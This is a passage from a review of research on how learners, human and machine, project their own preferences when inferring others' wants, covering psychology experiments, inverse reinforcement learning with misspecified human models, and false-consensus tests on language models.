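Tarantola and colleagues explain the results with a model in which preferences can enter at two points. One is the prior. Let Δv be the participant's bid for the snack the stranger chose minus the bid for the alternative, so that it is negative when the two disagree. Before any feedback, the participant gives the right answer a probability of

P = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔv))

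In this formula, β measures how strongly the participant's own preference shapes the prior. A box around the right snack multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and a box around the wrong one divides them by 4. A participant who starts 80% sure of the wrong snack needs only one correct box to reach even odds. Thirty boxes will typically include 24 correct and 6 misleading ones, and the surplus of 18 multiplies the odds by 4¹⁸, or about 69 billion, so the participant's starting belief hardly affects the final one.

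Preferences can also enter when the participant turns a belief into an answer. The model treats each decision as a point that moves between two boundaries, one for each snack. The point drifts towards the snack that the participant believes is right, but it also moves at random, and the participant gives whichever answer it reaches first. Stronger belief makes the drift faster, but only up to a limit, because nobody can be more than 100% sure. Some mistakes therefore remain even when the participant knows the answer. The participant's own preference moves the starting point towards the snack they like:

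z = 1/(1 + exp(−κΔv))

Here z is 0 at the boundary for the wrong snack and 1 at the boundary for the right one, and κ sets the strength of the bias. With the average drift and boundary settings fitted to the non-social group, a participant who is certain of the answer and starts at 0.5 will be wrong 3.9% of the time. Starting at 0.45 raises this to 5.4%, and starting at 0.55 lowers it to 2.8%. More feedback can't remove the difference, because it changes the drift but not the starting point.

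A model with both influences predicted answers and response times better than models with one or neither. Response times helped separate the two influences, because a biased starting point makes mistakes and correct answers differ in speed. The model predicted less well for the first presentation of each pair, where people's preferences seemed to matter even more than it predicted.

Strictly speaking, only the influence on the prior is projection, because only it changes what the participant believes about the stranger. A participant with a biased starting point is more like a cook who knows that Omar likes mild food but still sometimes reaches for the chilli. Someone who saw only the cook's dinners might not be able to tell this from a mistaken belief about what Omar likes.

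### When projecting pays

The researchers also simulated the task, with each of their 61 participants learning every other participant's preferences 1,000 times. They compared learners who used their own preferences with a neutral learner, who had an even prior and started every decision at the halfway point.

Using one's own preferences in the prior helped most at the beginning. The best version beat the neutral learner by 7.2 percentage points on the first trial, but this advantage almost disappeared once learning levelled off. A biased starting point gave an advantage of only 1.2 points on the first trial, but 0.2 points remained at the end. Over the whole task, the best combination of the two beat the neutral learner by 0.71 points, and the combination people actually used beat it by 0.69 points. The advantage grew as feedback became less reliable, reaching 1.8 points when the box was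 right only 60% of the time.

These results depend on people having similar tastes. The more a participant preferred a snack, the more likely other people were to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.48. When the researchers replaced the real preferences with random ones, learners who used their own preferences did worse than the neutral learner, but this loss was smaller than their gain with the real preferences. The participants' mixture of influences was the best of those tested when the chance of facing unrelated preferences was between 5% and 37%.

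In the worked example above, moving the starting point by 0.05 prevents some mistakes when the participant and the stranger agree and causes more when they don't, so it reduces mistakes overall only if they agree on more than about 58% of pairs. In the social group, participants shared the stranger's preference on about 62% of the trials where they had bid more for one snack than the other.

Tarantola and colleagues conclude that these influences may be useful rather than a defect. That seems right, but the neutral learner is a weak comparison because it starts with no information about snacks. A learner that started from each snack's popularity might well have outperformed both, just as guessing the population mean is more accurate than guessing from oneself in the earlier arithmetic. The simulations show only that one's own taste is better than no information when people mostly agree, as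 they did here. For the average pair of snacks, about 70% of people preferred the same one.

### Starting from oneself or from other people

In a human learner, projection is hard to separate from the assumption that people resemble each other. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, discuss an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik that shows why. An adult tasted raw broccoli with obvious pleasure and crackers with disgust, then asked a child for some. Seven of eight 14-month-olds offered the crackers, which children generally liked better. Among 18-month-olds, 69% of the offers were broccoli.

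Lucas and colleagues suggest that children begin with the hypothesis that everyone has the same preferences. This hypothesis is simpler than one that gives each person separate preferences, and a child who has seen only a few choices can dismiss the differences between people as noise. As the child sees more choices, the differences become too consistent to dismiss, and the more complex hypothesis becomes more probable under Bayes' rule. In their simulations, this produces a change like the one seen in children between 14 and 18 months.

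A child who thinks that all people want the same thing will also think that they want what the child wants, because the child, unlike a robot, is a person.

Adults need a starting point for predicting a new person's preferences, even though they know that tastes differ. Benistant, Guigon and colleagues (2026), in *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, studied this with a game in which participants saw a die roll and could report either the true number or a false one that paid more. After 50 rounds, participants kept playing while also predicting the reports of two groups, one after the other. One group cheated 88% of the time and the other 22%, and the order of the groups varied between participants. The experimenters had simulated both groups, but participants believed they were real.

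The researchers described each person's preferences with two numbers:

value of cheating = α × (extra money) + δ

where α is the weight on money and δ, usually negative, is the moral cost of cheating. They then compared three accounts of how 28 participants formed their priors about each group:

- They used their own α and δ for both groups.
- They used their own for the first group, then carried over what they had learned about it to the second.
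- They used their own for the first group and a mixture of the two for the second.

The model in which participants started from their own preferences both times fitted best. The researchers estimated a 98.6% probability that it was the most common of their six candidate models, which combined the three priors with two versions of the moral cost. After 50 predictions about one group, participants seem to have started again from their own preferences.

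This finding is narrow. All three accounts assume that participants start from their own preferences, so the comparison can't show whether they do, or instead start from a neutral guess or an idea of the typical person. The experimenters had also told participants that the two groups behaved differently, which gave them a good reason to ignore the first group when predicting the second. And participants learned within about ten trials, which left few predictions from which to estimate a prior.

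Learning about other people also changed participants' own choices. Participants cheated on 55% of their own rounds at the start and on 70% while they were learning about the dishonest group. Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan (2016), in *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want*, found a similar shift in patience. They had 738 people aged 14 to 24 choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, then learn how somebody else made such choices. Participants' own choices tended to move towards the other person's. A researcher who measured people's preferences only after they had learned about someone else could therefore mistake conformity for projection. The snack and cheating experiments avoid this by measuring participants' own preferences first.

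In the model that Moutoussis and colleagues use, both shifts come from the same inference. The learner's estimate of the other person's taste is a weighted average of the evidence about that person and the learner's own taste, with weights

1/σₒ² for the evidence, and 1/(2σᵣ² + σₛ²) for the learner's own taste

where σₒ² is the uncertainty left by the evidence, σₛ² is the learner's uncertainty about their own taste, and σᵣ² is the variance of tastes in the group they both belong to. The factor of 2 appears because both people can differ from the group's average. A learner who thinks that the group is varied should project less, and one with good evidence about the other person should hardly project at all.

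### A study that found no projection

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, looked for the same link in judgements of generosity and didn't find it. Seventy-three students played online in groups of four to eight. In each round, one player chose between two ways of allotting points to themselves and a partner, and the partner predicted the choice and then saw it. Players switched between the two roles. Each payoff was a random number of points from 1 to 5, and players had eight seconds to respond.

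The researchers fitted the same reward function to each person's choices and predictions. The function weights the chooser's own payoff, the other player's payoff, being behind ("envy") and being ahead ("guilt"). Three exponents set how quickly these concerns grow with the amounts at stake, and another parameter measures how random the choices are. The researchers used the choices to estimate what each person wanted, and the predictions to estimate what that person initially believed other people wanted.

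If people projected their own preferences, more generous participants would initially expect more generosity from others. The correlation between participants' own altruism and the altruism they expected was 0.03, and for self-interest it was 0.06. Across all eight parameters, the correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.20, and none was statistically significant. On average, participants disliked being ahead more than being behind, but expected others to dislike being behind more. Stanley and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the idea that observers project their own preferences.

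With 73 people, though, a correlation of 0.03 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.20 to 0.26. Measurement error also weakens correlations. When the researchers simulated choosers with known preferences, their estimates correlated 0.86 with the true values for altruism, but only 0.60 for guilt. If they estimated people's beliefs equally well, a true correlation would shrink by a factor of 0.86², or 0.74, for altruism and 0.36 for guilt. The data would then be compatible with true correlations of up to about 0.35 for altruism and 0.45 for guilt. Even these limits may be too low, because beliefs change during the game and are probably harder to estimate than preferences. The study is good evidence against strong projection of altruism, but not against a moderate amount.

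The subject matter doesn't explain the difference from the other experiments, because He and colleagues also asked people to share money with strangers and found slopes between 0.47 and 0.59. But participants in that study predicted the average answer to a problem they had just faced themselves, and got no feedback. Stanley's participants saw a real choice after every prediction, so their initial beliefs mattered mainly in the first few rounds with each partner. The researchers had to infer those beliefs from a series of predictions. Their model also has no counterpart to the biased starting point in the snack experiment, so they couldn't have identified that influence separately.

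Another difference is that Stanley's predictors had something to gain from the choice they were predicting. A selfish predictor who imagines being the chooser will expect a selfish choice, but one who hopes for a large payoff may expect a generous choice. These effects could cancel out and leave no correlation. They can't cancel out in the snack task, because imagining oneself in the stranger's place and being drawn to a snack both favour the snack the participant likes. Nobody has shown that wishful thinking hid projection in Stanley's experiment, but the design can't rule it out.

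A more direct test would compare each player's first prediction about a new partner with what that player would choose in the same game. This wouldn't require estimating every belief in the reward function. Having some players predict choices in games where they receive nothing would also remove their incentive to hope for a particular choice.

### Predicting what a machine will choose

People have some reason to predict other people's choices from their own, since they are people too. He and colleagues' main experiment tested predictions about an AI, where this reason doesn't apply. Another 300 Americans made the same nine choices, then predicted what GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, would choose on average when acting for a human user. The projection coefficients ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Averaged over the problems, they were 87% as large as those for predictions about people. People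 who used AI more didn't project noticeably less.

To check whether participants were just repeating their own remembered answers, the researchers also asked them to predict how the AI would share 200 tokens, a problem they hadn't faced themselves. Those who had given away an extra 10% of their tokens in the 100-token or 300-token version predicted that the AI would give away about 4% more of the 200. Their choices about risk were much less informative. This suggests that people projected something like their own generosity, not just particular answers.

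They also expected the AI to resemble people in general. When there were 100 tokens to share, participants gave 27 on average and the AI gave 49, but participants predicted that it would give 32. He and colleagues represent the two mistakes separately:

prediction = ρ × (own choice) + (1 − ρ) × (average human choice) + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

Someone who fully anticipated how the AI differs from people would have an r of 1, but the estimates were between 0.08 and 0.20. Newer models might choose more like the average person, which would make a low r less harmful. Self-projection would still be a problem, because people with different preferences would each expect the same AI to choose as they do.

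This could lead people to delegate too much. Suppose the AI chooses what is best for the average person, and someone's ideal choice differs from that by θ. If their loss is the square of the difference, they lose θ² by delegating but expect to lose only (1 − ρ)²θ². When ρ is 0.4, they expect 36% of the true loss.

### What carries over to machine learners

We can't infer from these experiments how much a machine projects, because the participants came from the same population as the people they were learning about, and a machine doesn't. In the snack simulations, projection stopped helping when that similarity disappeared.

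The methods are easier to transfer to machines. A researcher could record a machine's own choices, then have it learn the preferences of people who agree with it and people who don't. If it makes more mistakes about the people who disagree, and the gap closes with more evidence, the likely cause is its prior. If the gap persists, the machine may have a wrong model of how people choose or a bias in how it produces answers. Repeating the test without mentioning a person, as Tarantola and colleagues did, would help show whether the problem lies in the machine's model of people.

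The human results matter more directly when people's guesses about other people become training data. Suppose a company asks workers to choose the answers that a typical user would prefer, and the workers project with a ρ of 0.5. If the workers are typical users, their errors will tend to cancel out, as they did when participants predicted each other's gifts. But if their tastes differ from the users' by an average of 20 points on some scale, their guesses will be off by an average of 10 points in the same direction. Hiring more workers of the same kind won't correct this, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn the error.

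## Simulations of learners that use themselves as a model of the human

In a simulation, the programmer sets the preferences of both the learner and the agent it observes, and so can measure the error in the learner's guesses directly, whereas researchers studying people first have to estimate what each participant wants. The programmer can also make the observed agent plan differently from the learner.

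### An agent that puts itself in the other's place

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) presents the most literal use of oneself as a model, a method called Self Other-Modeling for games between two artificial agents. Each agent can see the whole board but not the other's goal. An agent guesses its partner's goal by working out which goal would have made the agent itself move as the partner did. Psychological work, including Gordon's simulation theory, inspired the design.

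Each agent has one neural network, which gives a probability for every possible move a:

P(a | s, own goal, other's goal; θ)

Here s is the board as seen from the player's position, and θ is the network's weights. The agent starts by treating all possible goals for its partner as equally likely. When the partner moves, the agent runs its own network from the partner's position, replacing its own goal in the input with z, a guess at the partner's goal. It then adjusts z, but not θ, to make the partner's move more probable, usually making ten adjustments per move. On its own turn, it puts its best guess in the input for the partner's goal and chooses a move. After each game, reinforcement learning updates θ.

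This method is close to IRL with the learner's own policy as the choice model. The agent assumes that its partner would act as it does given the same goal, but it doesn't assume what the partner's goal is. An agent collecting orange coins therefore has no initial bias towards thinking that its partner wants orange too. When the agent simulates its partner, it enters its own true goal as the other player's goal, which assumes that the partner already knows it.

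In the coin game, each agent has a target colour, and both receive the same reward:

R = (coins of A's colour)² + (coins of B's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

There are four coins of each colour. Collecting all the coins of the two target colours and none of the third earns 32, while collecting everything earns 16. An agent that doesn't know its partner's colour can't tell which of the other coins to leave.

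Raileanu and colleagues compared their method, Self Other-Modeling, with three baselines. One had no model of the partner, one also trained its network to predict the partner's next move, and one used a separate network for that prediction. Self Other-Modeling earned more reward than all three. The two baselines that predicted moves were correct about half the time but did not learn what the partner wanted, since they picked up as many coins of the useless colour as of the partner's colour.

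In the recipe game, the agents compete for ingredients, and there are only enough for one of them to finish. Self Other-Modeling won about 75–80% of games against the baselines, which won 15–20%. It lost by a large margin to an agent that knew its opponent's recipe from the start. Across the three games, it correctly inferred the other agent's goal and stuck with that inference in roughly 60–80% of episodes.

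In the door game, one agent has to walk through a door, which stays open only while the other stands on the matching switch. The agent at the switches must therefore ignore its own goal and work out which door its partner is heading for. If it had only ever stood on switches, its own policy would not help, because it would never have learned to walk to a door. Raileanu and colleagues drew the players at random from a pool of five and hid their identities, which prevented any agent from settling into one role. The agents learned both roles and could then use their own policies to infer each other's goals.

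This shows that a learner can use itself as a model of someone in a different role, provided it has learned that role too. The method's lead over the two predictors was smaller than in the other games, partly because agents took longer to recognise their partner's goal. All five players had learned the same game by the same method, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when the other agent plans differently. Raileanu and colleagues left that question, and how the method handles unfamiliar partners, to later work.

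*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) says that recent methods mainly train a dedicated module to represent other agents, and contrasts them with Self Other-Modeling. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026), for example, Petran and Edelkamp train a separate network to predict which piece of food an opponent is heading for when fog hides part of the map. To train it, they label each stretch of a recorded game with the food the opponent eventually reached. Where training succeeded, agents with this network earned at least 95% of an even share against the opponent they had trained with. On the map with more scattered food, agents without it earned 77–88%. The advantage carried over to an unfamiliar opponent that also looked for food, but in well-trained agents it disappeared against one that followed the learner around.

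A separate network removes the need to assume that the opponent plans as the learner does. This one relies instead on the assumption that opponents want whatever they end up with, which is reasonable for agents foraging in a maze but less so for people.

### Giving in to temptation

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) use an example to show how the preference a learner infers depends on how it assumes the person plans. Alice sets out for lunch, walks towards a vegetarian cafe, and turns into a donut shop on the way. An identical donut shop is closer to where she started, so her walk was inefficient whichever food she preferred.

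They explain it with hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward loses value quickly over the first few steps of delay and more slowly after that. A reward of U that is d steps away feels worth

U / (1 + kd)

where k sets the strength of the discounting. To see how this works, suppose that k is 1, the cafe is worth 12 to Alice and a donut 6. At the start the cafe is nine steps away and feels worth 1.2. The nearer donut shop is five steps away and feels worth 1.0, and the other is six steps away and feels worth 0.86. She sets off for the cafe. Five steps later the cafe feels worth 2.4, but the second donut shop is now one step away and a donut feels worth 3. A "naive" planner doesn't foresee this change of mind. A "sophisticated" one does, and may take a longer route to keep away from the donuts.

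A learner that plans consistently, and assumes Alice does too, can't explain the walk. If she had wanted a donut most, she would have gone to the nearer shop, and if she had wanted the cafe most, she would have kept going. The learner has to treat part of the walk as random error, so it learns little about her preferences. A learner that allows for naive planning can explain every step. If a donut is worth 6 and k is 1, the cafe must be worth between 10 and 15. Below that range she would have gone straight to the nearer shop, and above it she would have resisted the donut.

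The consistent learner does worse when it is given more walks. Evans and colleagues tested models on three walks, two that ended with donuts and one that ended at the cafe after a detour. The model without time inconsistency inferred that the walker preferred donuts and treated the detour as noise. The model that allowed for temptation assigned a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe, even though the walker had chosen donuts more often.

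When 50 people judged the same three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with their model, but with so few judges, people in general could easily be evenly split. An earlier experiment gives better evidence that people consider temptation. After seeing two walks that suggested the walker preferred the cafe, 120 people rated explanations of a third walk. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. People who hadn't seen the first two walks more often suggested that the walker didn't know about the nearer donut shop or liked the farther one better.

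Allowing for more kinds of planning therefore removes a mistake but adds uncertainty. Evans and colleagues also still make the normative assumption that the undiscounted values are what Alice really prefers. The podcast host Daniel Filan objected to a similar example about cake, arguing that people can care about their health and still reasonably eat some.

### What it costs to assume that people are rational

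Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a learner loses by treating a biased person as merely noisy. They simulated people who were short-sighted, too optimistic, too sure of their control over events, or irrational in several other ways. In one set of small random tasks there were 64 candidate reward functions. They scored each learner by

−log P(true reward function | behaviour)

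so that a lower score is better. A learner that considers all 64 candidates equally likely scores 4.2. One that has become confident in the wrong answer, and gives the true one a probability of 0.1%, scores 6.9.

Learners that assumed people are noisily rational sometimes scored worse than they would have by ignoring the behaviour and keeping their prior. For example, in a grid with a small reward nearby and a large one further off, a short-sighted person goes for the small one because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider the large one. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the two rewards are worth about the same.

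Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person could be easier to learn from than a rational one, if the learner knew the bias. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically under all four, so their behaviour supplied only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 units of information. Short-sighted drivers, who planned three steps ahead, supplied 0.70 units because their choices depended more on what they wanted.

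The learner often did better than the noisily rational one when it had the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, so projecting one's own way of planning can help. A short-sighted learner that assumed everyone else was short-sighted too could understand short-sighted people better than a perfectly rational learner that assumed everyone was rational.

### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases to program in, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn them in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their planner is a neural network that predicts a person's moves from a map and a reward function. Training can adjust the network, the reward function or both until the predicted moves match the person's.

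Because of the impossibility theorem, they needed extra assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which in practice meant using one network for every map. They then added one of two further assumptions:

- The person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate an optimal planner, then changes to fit the person.
- The learner already knows what the person wants in some tasks. The network learns the person's biases from these tasks and then infers the rewards in the others.

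They tested both versions on 14-by-14 mazes with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. The simulated people included an optimal planner and five biased ones, each tested with and without random noise in its moves. The score is the true reward earned by planning perfectly for the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The results below average the published scores within each group of six.

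| How the learner models the person | No random noise | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learned network, with some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Learned network, starting from an optimal planner | 87% | 86% |
| Learned network, with neither assumption | 3% | 3% |
| Fixed network that imitates an optimal planner | 87% | 47% |
| Fixed network that imitates a noisily rational planner | 75% | 85% |
| Exact optimal planner instead of a network | 96% | 48% |

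Among the networks, those that learned the person's biases did best overall. But the network only approximates planning, which reduces its performance. For an optimal person without noise, the exact planner scored 98%, compared with 87% for the network that had learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases.

The table also suggests that random moves were a bigger problem than bias in these mazes. The exact planner, which assumed that everyone was optimal, scored 97.5% with an overconfident person who made no random moves. It scored 8.7% when the same person's moves were noisy, because it had to treat every random move as deliberate.

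The scoring helps explain why bias did so little harm. Shah told Filan in 2020 that success depended mostly on finding the most valuable square. A biased person who eventually gets there reveals its location, even if the learner misjudges much of the rest. Chan and colleagues scored the probability of the whole reward function, which may be one reason they found that ignoring bias did so much harm. They also used exact models of each bias in their comparisons, so network error didn't hide the benefit of modeling bias.

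When the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same, the network with neither further assumption predicted 72% of an optimal person's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. But the reward function the first network inferred was almost useless, so a developer who compared the two only on their predictions would have chosen the wrong one.

Shah and colleagues studied only simulated people. Their first assumption is also strong, since a person may be overconfident about driving and cautious about money. Knowing what someone wants in some tasks is difficult too, though Filan mentions a trick from economics, which is to pay people in lottery tickets. If people want the tickets at all, two with the same chance of winning should be worth twice as much to them as one, so the experimenter knows part of their reward function. Shah said in the same interview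 that he wouldn't bet on the paper mattering for the alignment of very capable AI, because he expected such systems to learn more by asking people what they want than by watching them.

Methods like these are also limited because they assume a fixed way of behaving, while people change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out this assumption and studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning the task.

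### When a small error in the human model matters

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it might not. They measure the model's error by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the two match and grows as the model gives too little probability to actions the person takes.

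Their first result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as adding any amount of chilli between none and a whole jar. For any set of observations, any assumed model and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person for whom the model stays within that limit but the learner still infers the wrong reward function. The squared error in the inferred reward function is more than half the largest possible.

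One of their examples can be adapted to cooking. Suppose Omar likes mild food but has an odd attraction to using exactly one full jar of chilli. The attraction covers such a narrow range of amounts that it barely affects his behaviour overall, and a noisily rational model describes him almost perfectly. If the learner observes only one dinner, in which Omar uses a full jar, it will conclude that he loves chilli. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. The proof requires the person's quirks to lie exactly where the observations fall, and although Omar is more likely to use a full jar than any other exact amount, he would almost never do so.

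Their second result gives a condition that rules out such cases:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(person ‖ model)]

Here θ* contains the parameters of the true reward function and θ̃ contains the learner's estimates of them. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action changes with the parameters. The condition, strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of that probability to curve downwards everywhere by at least an amount set by c. An action therefore can't become less likely and then more likely again as a reward rises.

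The learner chooses the θ̃ that best fits the behaviour under the assumed model. On average, θ* can fit worse than θ̃ by no more than the KL divergence, so if the fit worsens quickly away from θ̃, θ* must be close to it. With a divergence of 0.02, the typical error is at most 0.2 when c is 1 and at most 0.63 when c is 0.1. The guarantee is therefore weak when behaviour hardly depends on what the person wants, as with the far-sighted drivers in Chan's simulation.

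Ordinary behaviour can violate the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing someone go up is therefore consistent with either range, and a learner with a slightly wrong model might infer the wrong one.

In their simulations, though, small errors in the model of the human led to small errors in the inferred reward. They simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged how their actions would turn out, or had not finished learning the task. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect play inferred the wrong landing spot, and its error shrank as its model got closer to how they actually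 played. This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the pad, and the experimenters had pooled the ten players into one model of human play.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that misjudging how noisy a person's behavior is only rescales the reward function. A robot that makes this mistake will misjudge how much Ruth cares about the differences between dishes, but it will still rank the dishes correctly. The result holds only if the person sometimes makes random errors and the noise level stays constant. If the noise level varies, the ranking can be wrong, as in Xing's example of uneven attention.

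A more serious error is to confuse what people want for its own sake with what they want because it leads to something else. Ruth may prefer a full jar of stock cubes to an empty one because she plans to make soup. A robot that treats the full jar as the goal could keep buying stock cubes and never cook. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that in one simple environment, even a slight confusion of this kind produces a reward function whose best policy earns −1 under the true reward function. The result holds for any distribution of comparisons that links all the states, so it doesn't depend on an unlucky sample.

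This doesn't contradict the bound from Hong and colleagues, which limits the error in the learned reward function's parameters, not the harm from acting on that function. They note that some environments amplify small differences between the true reward and the learned one.

### Assuming that people see what the learner sees

A learner can also go wrong by assuming that the human sees the situation as it does. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person standing in a bike lane. A naive observer might think the person is trying to get hit by a bicycle, when they may not have noticed that they are in a bike lane.

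In standard IRL, the learner assumes that the person plans with the true transition function T, which gives the probability of each outcome of each action. Rane and colleagues let the person plan with a simplified version T̃, which leaves out whatever they haven't noticed or don't understand. The learner then infers both unknowns together:

P(R, T̃ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

They also give a formal limit on what a learner can lose by ignoring T̃. The difference in value between the policies that the two kinds of learner arrive at is at most

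γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · max‖T − T̃‖₁

where R_max is the largest reward or penalty, and γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The last term is the largest difference between the real and perceived outcomes of any action. The possible loss therefore grows with the size of the misunderstanding, and grows quickly when the future matters a lot.

The formula gives an upper bound on the loss, which is often too loose to be useful. Suppose γ is 0.9 and R_max is 1. If a person thinks an open passage is a wall, the last term is 2 and the bound is 180, although no two policies in such a task can differ in value by more than 20. The bound becomes informative when the misunderstanding is small. If the person is wrong about the chance of one outcome by one percentage point, the last term is 0.02 and the loss is at most 1.8.

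The stronger evidence that a learner can infer the wrong reward comes from a set of three mazes. Each has a pink goal, a yellow goal and large blocks, some of which have light-coloured notches that a person can walk through. One simulated person prefers the pink goal but believes that every block is solid. In the first maze she can reach the pink goal without using a notch, so she goes there. In the other two she would have to use a notch to reach it, so she goes to the yellow goal.

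Suppose that people go to their preferred goal 90% of the time when they think they can reach both, and that each preference is equally likely at first. She chooses pink once and yellow twice. A learner that sees the notches and assumes she does too assigns a 90% probability to her preferring yellow. A learner that gives equal weight to the possibility that she doesn't see them assigns an 83% probability to her preferring pink, because she would then have thought yellow was the only goal she could reach in two of the mazes. In the simulations by Rane and colleagues, the standard learner likewise chose yellow with confidence, and the learner that inferred both her preference and whether she saw the notches chose pink.

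They then showed the same routes to 100 people. In this hardest case 70% correctly answered that the person preferred pink, and at least 98% were right in the three easier cases. People clearly can allow for what someone else has failed to notice, but the instructions had told them that some walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would think of this unprompted. The programmers had similarly told the learner which feature the person might miss, but a real street has far too many such features to list.

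Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, reverse the problem by taking the reward function as known and inferring what a person tends to overlook. In their simplified driving task, a driver strongly inclined to ignore ice drives straight over two patches of it and risks sliding into parked cars. A learner that assumed she had seen the ice might conclude that she didn't mind the risk.

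One study simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits of attention and tried to recover those habits from 125 drives each. Its method was better at detecting a tendency to ignore traffic cones than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty was 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Drivers therefore had such a strong reason to notice parked cars that they usually did so whatever their habits, and their driving revealed little about whether they tended to ignore them.

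## Experiments that ask language models what people want

In IRL, a learner's own preferences can only enter through a prior, a choice model or a list of features that somebody wrote down. A language model doesn't have these separate parts. It uses the same network to say which stew it would choose and which stew Omar would choose, so whatever makes it lean towards chilli in the first answer could also affect the second.

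People rely on the second kind of answer in several ways. A kitchen assistant may have to guess what Omar would like before he has said anything. Social scientists use language models as simulated participants, often giving each one a persona, which is an invented name and background. In AI feedback, a language model replaces the people who compare answers. It picks which of two recipes a user would prefer, and engineers train a reward model on its picks. If the labelling model projects, the reward model will learn its mistakes, just as it would learn those of human labellers.

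### Telling a model what it chose

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, ran the original false consensus experiment on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. They used its four stories about a student who has to choose between two options:

- writing a term paper alone or in a group that shares one grade
- signing a form at a supermarket or refusing
- paying a speeding ticket that contains errors or contesting it
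- voting for or against spending on space research

Choi and colleagues gave each model 40 personas, all of them students, and first asked what each persona would choose. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story, all 40 made the same choice. The test compares estimates made by people who chose differently, so they then told each persona which option it had chosen, ran every persona once with each option, and asked what percentage of other people would agree.

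The table gives the gap for each model and story in percentage points. The gap is the average estimate for the first option from personas told they had chosen it, minus the average estimate for that option from personas told they had chosen the other.

| Story and first option | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper: work alone | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Supermarket: sign | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
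| Speeding ticket: pay | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Space research: vote for | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 |

Twelve of the 16 gaps are statistically significant. The largest is Mixtral's in the supermarket story, where it estimated that 76% of people would sign when it had supposedly signed itself, and 36% when it had supposedly refused. But the significance tests treat the 40 personas as independent people, when they behave more like copies of one person. For example, Claude's gap in the term paper story was 20 points whatever the persona's culture or gender.

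The main weakness is that the models hadn't made the choices themselves. Telling a model "you chose to sign" may raise its estimate for signing regardless of what it would have preferred, just as social security digits raised people's offers for chocolate. The gaps are therefore a better measure of anchoring on an assigned choice than of projection.

The models' real choices suggest that projection was weak at best. All 40 personas of GPT-4, Claude and Mixtral chose to contest the speeding ticket. Yet even when the prompt assigned them that same choice, the three models estimated that 60%, 70% and 57% of people would pay. If they had projected their own choice, they would have expected most people to contest. In the supermarket story, all of LLaMA's personas refused to sign, but LLaMA estimated that about 70% of people would sign, whichever choice the prompt assigned. Some projection could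 still have lowered these estimates, but we can't tell without knowing what real students would choose or what the models would estimate with no assigned choice.

Choi and colleagues also varied the prompts, and those results fit anchoring too. When the prompt included an argument against the assigned choice, the gap in the supermarket story reversed for all four models. Claude's went from 25.5 to −29.5 and Mixtral's from 40.5 to −33.0. Adding a passage of irrelevant reasoning raised LLaMA's gap from 1.0 to 37.0. If the models had stable estimates of what people want, one added paragraph shouldn't change them this much.

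Asking the models to reason before they gave an estimate often reduced the gap, but not reliably enough to count as a remedy. Mixtral's gap fell from 40.5 to 14.6 in the supermarket story, and GPT-4's fell from 20.0 to 0.3 in the space research story. When GPT-4 also had to reconsider its reasoning, though, its supermarket gap grew from 8.3 to 24.5.

### The same experiment with newer models

*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 12 classic experiments for language models, including the false consensus study, and ran them on ten newer models such as Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. In its version of the false consensus study, the simulated participants make their own choices before estimating how many others would do the same, which removes the main fault of the earlier test.

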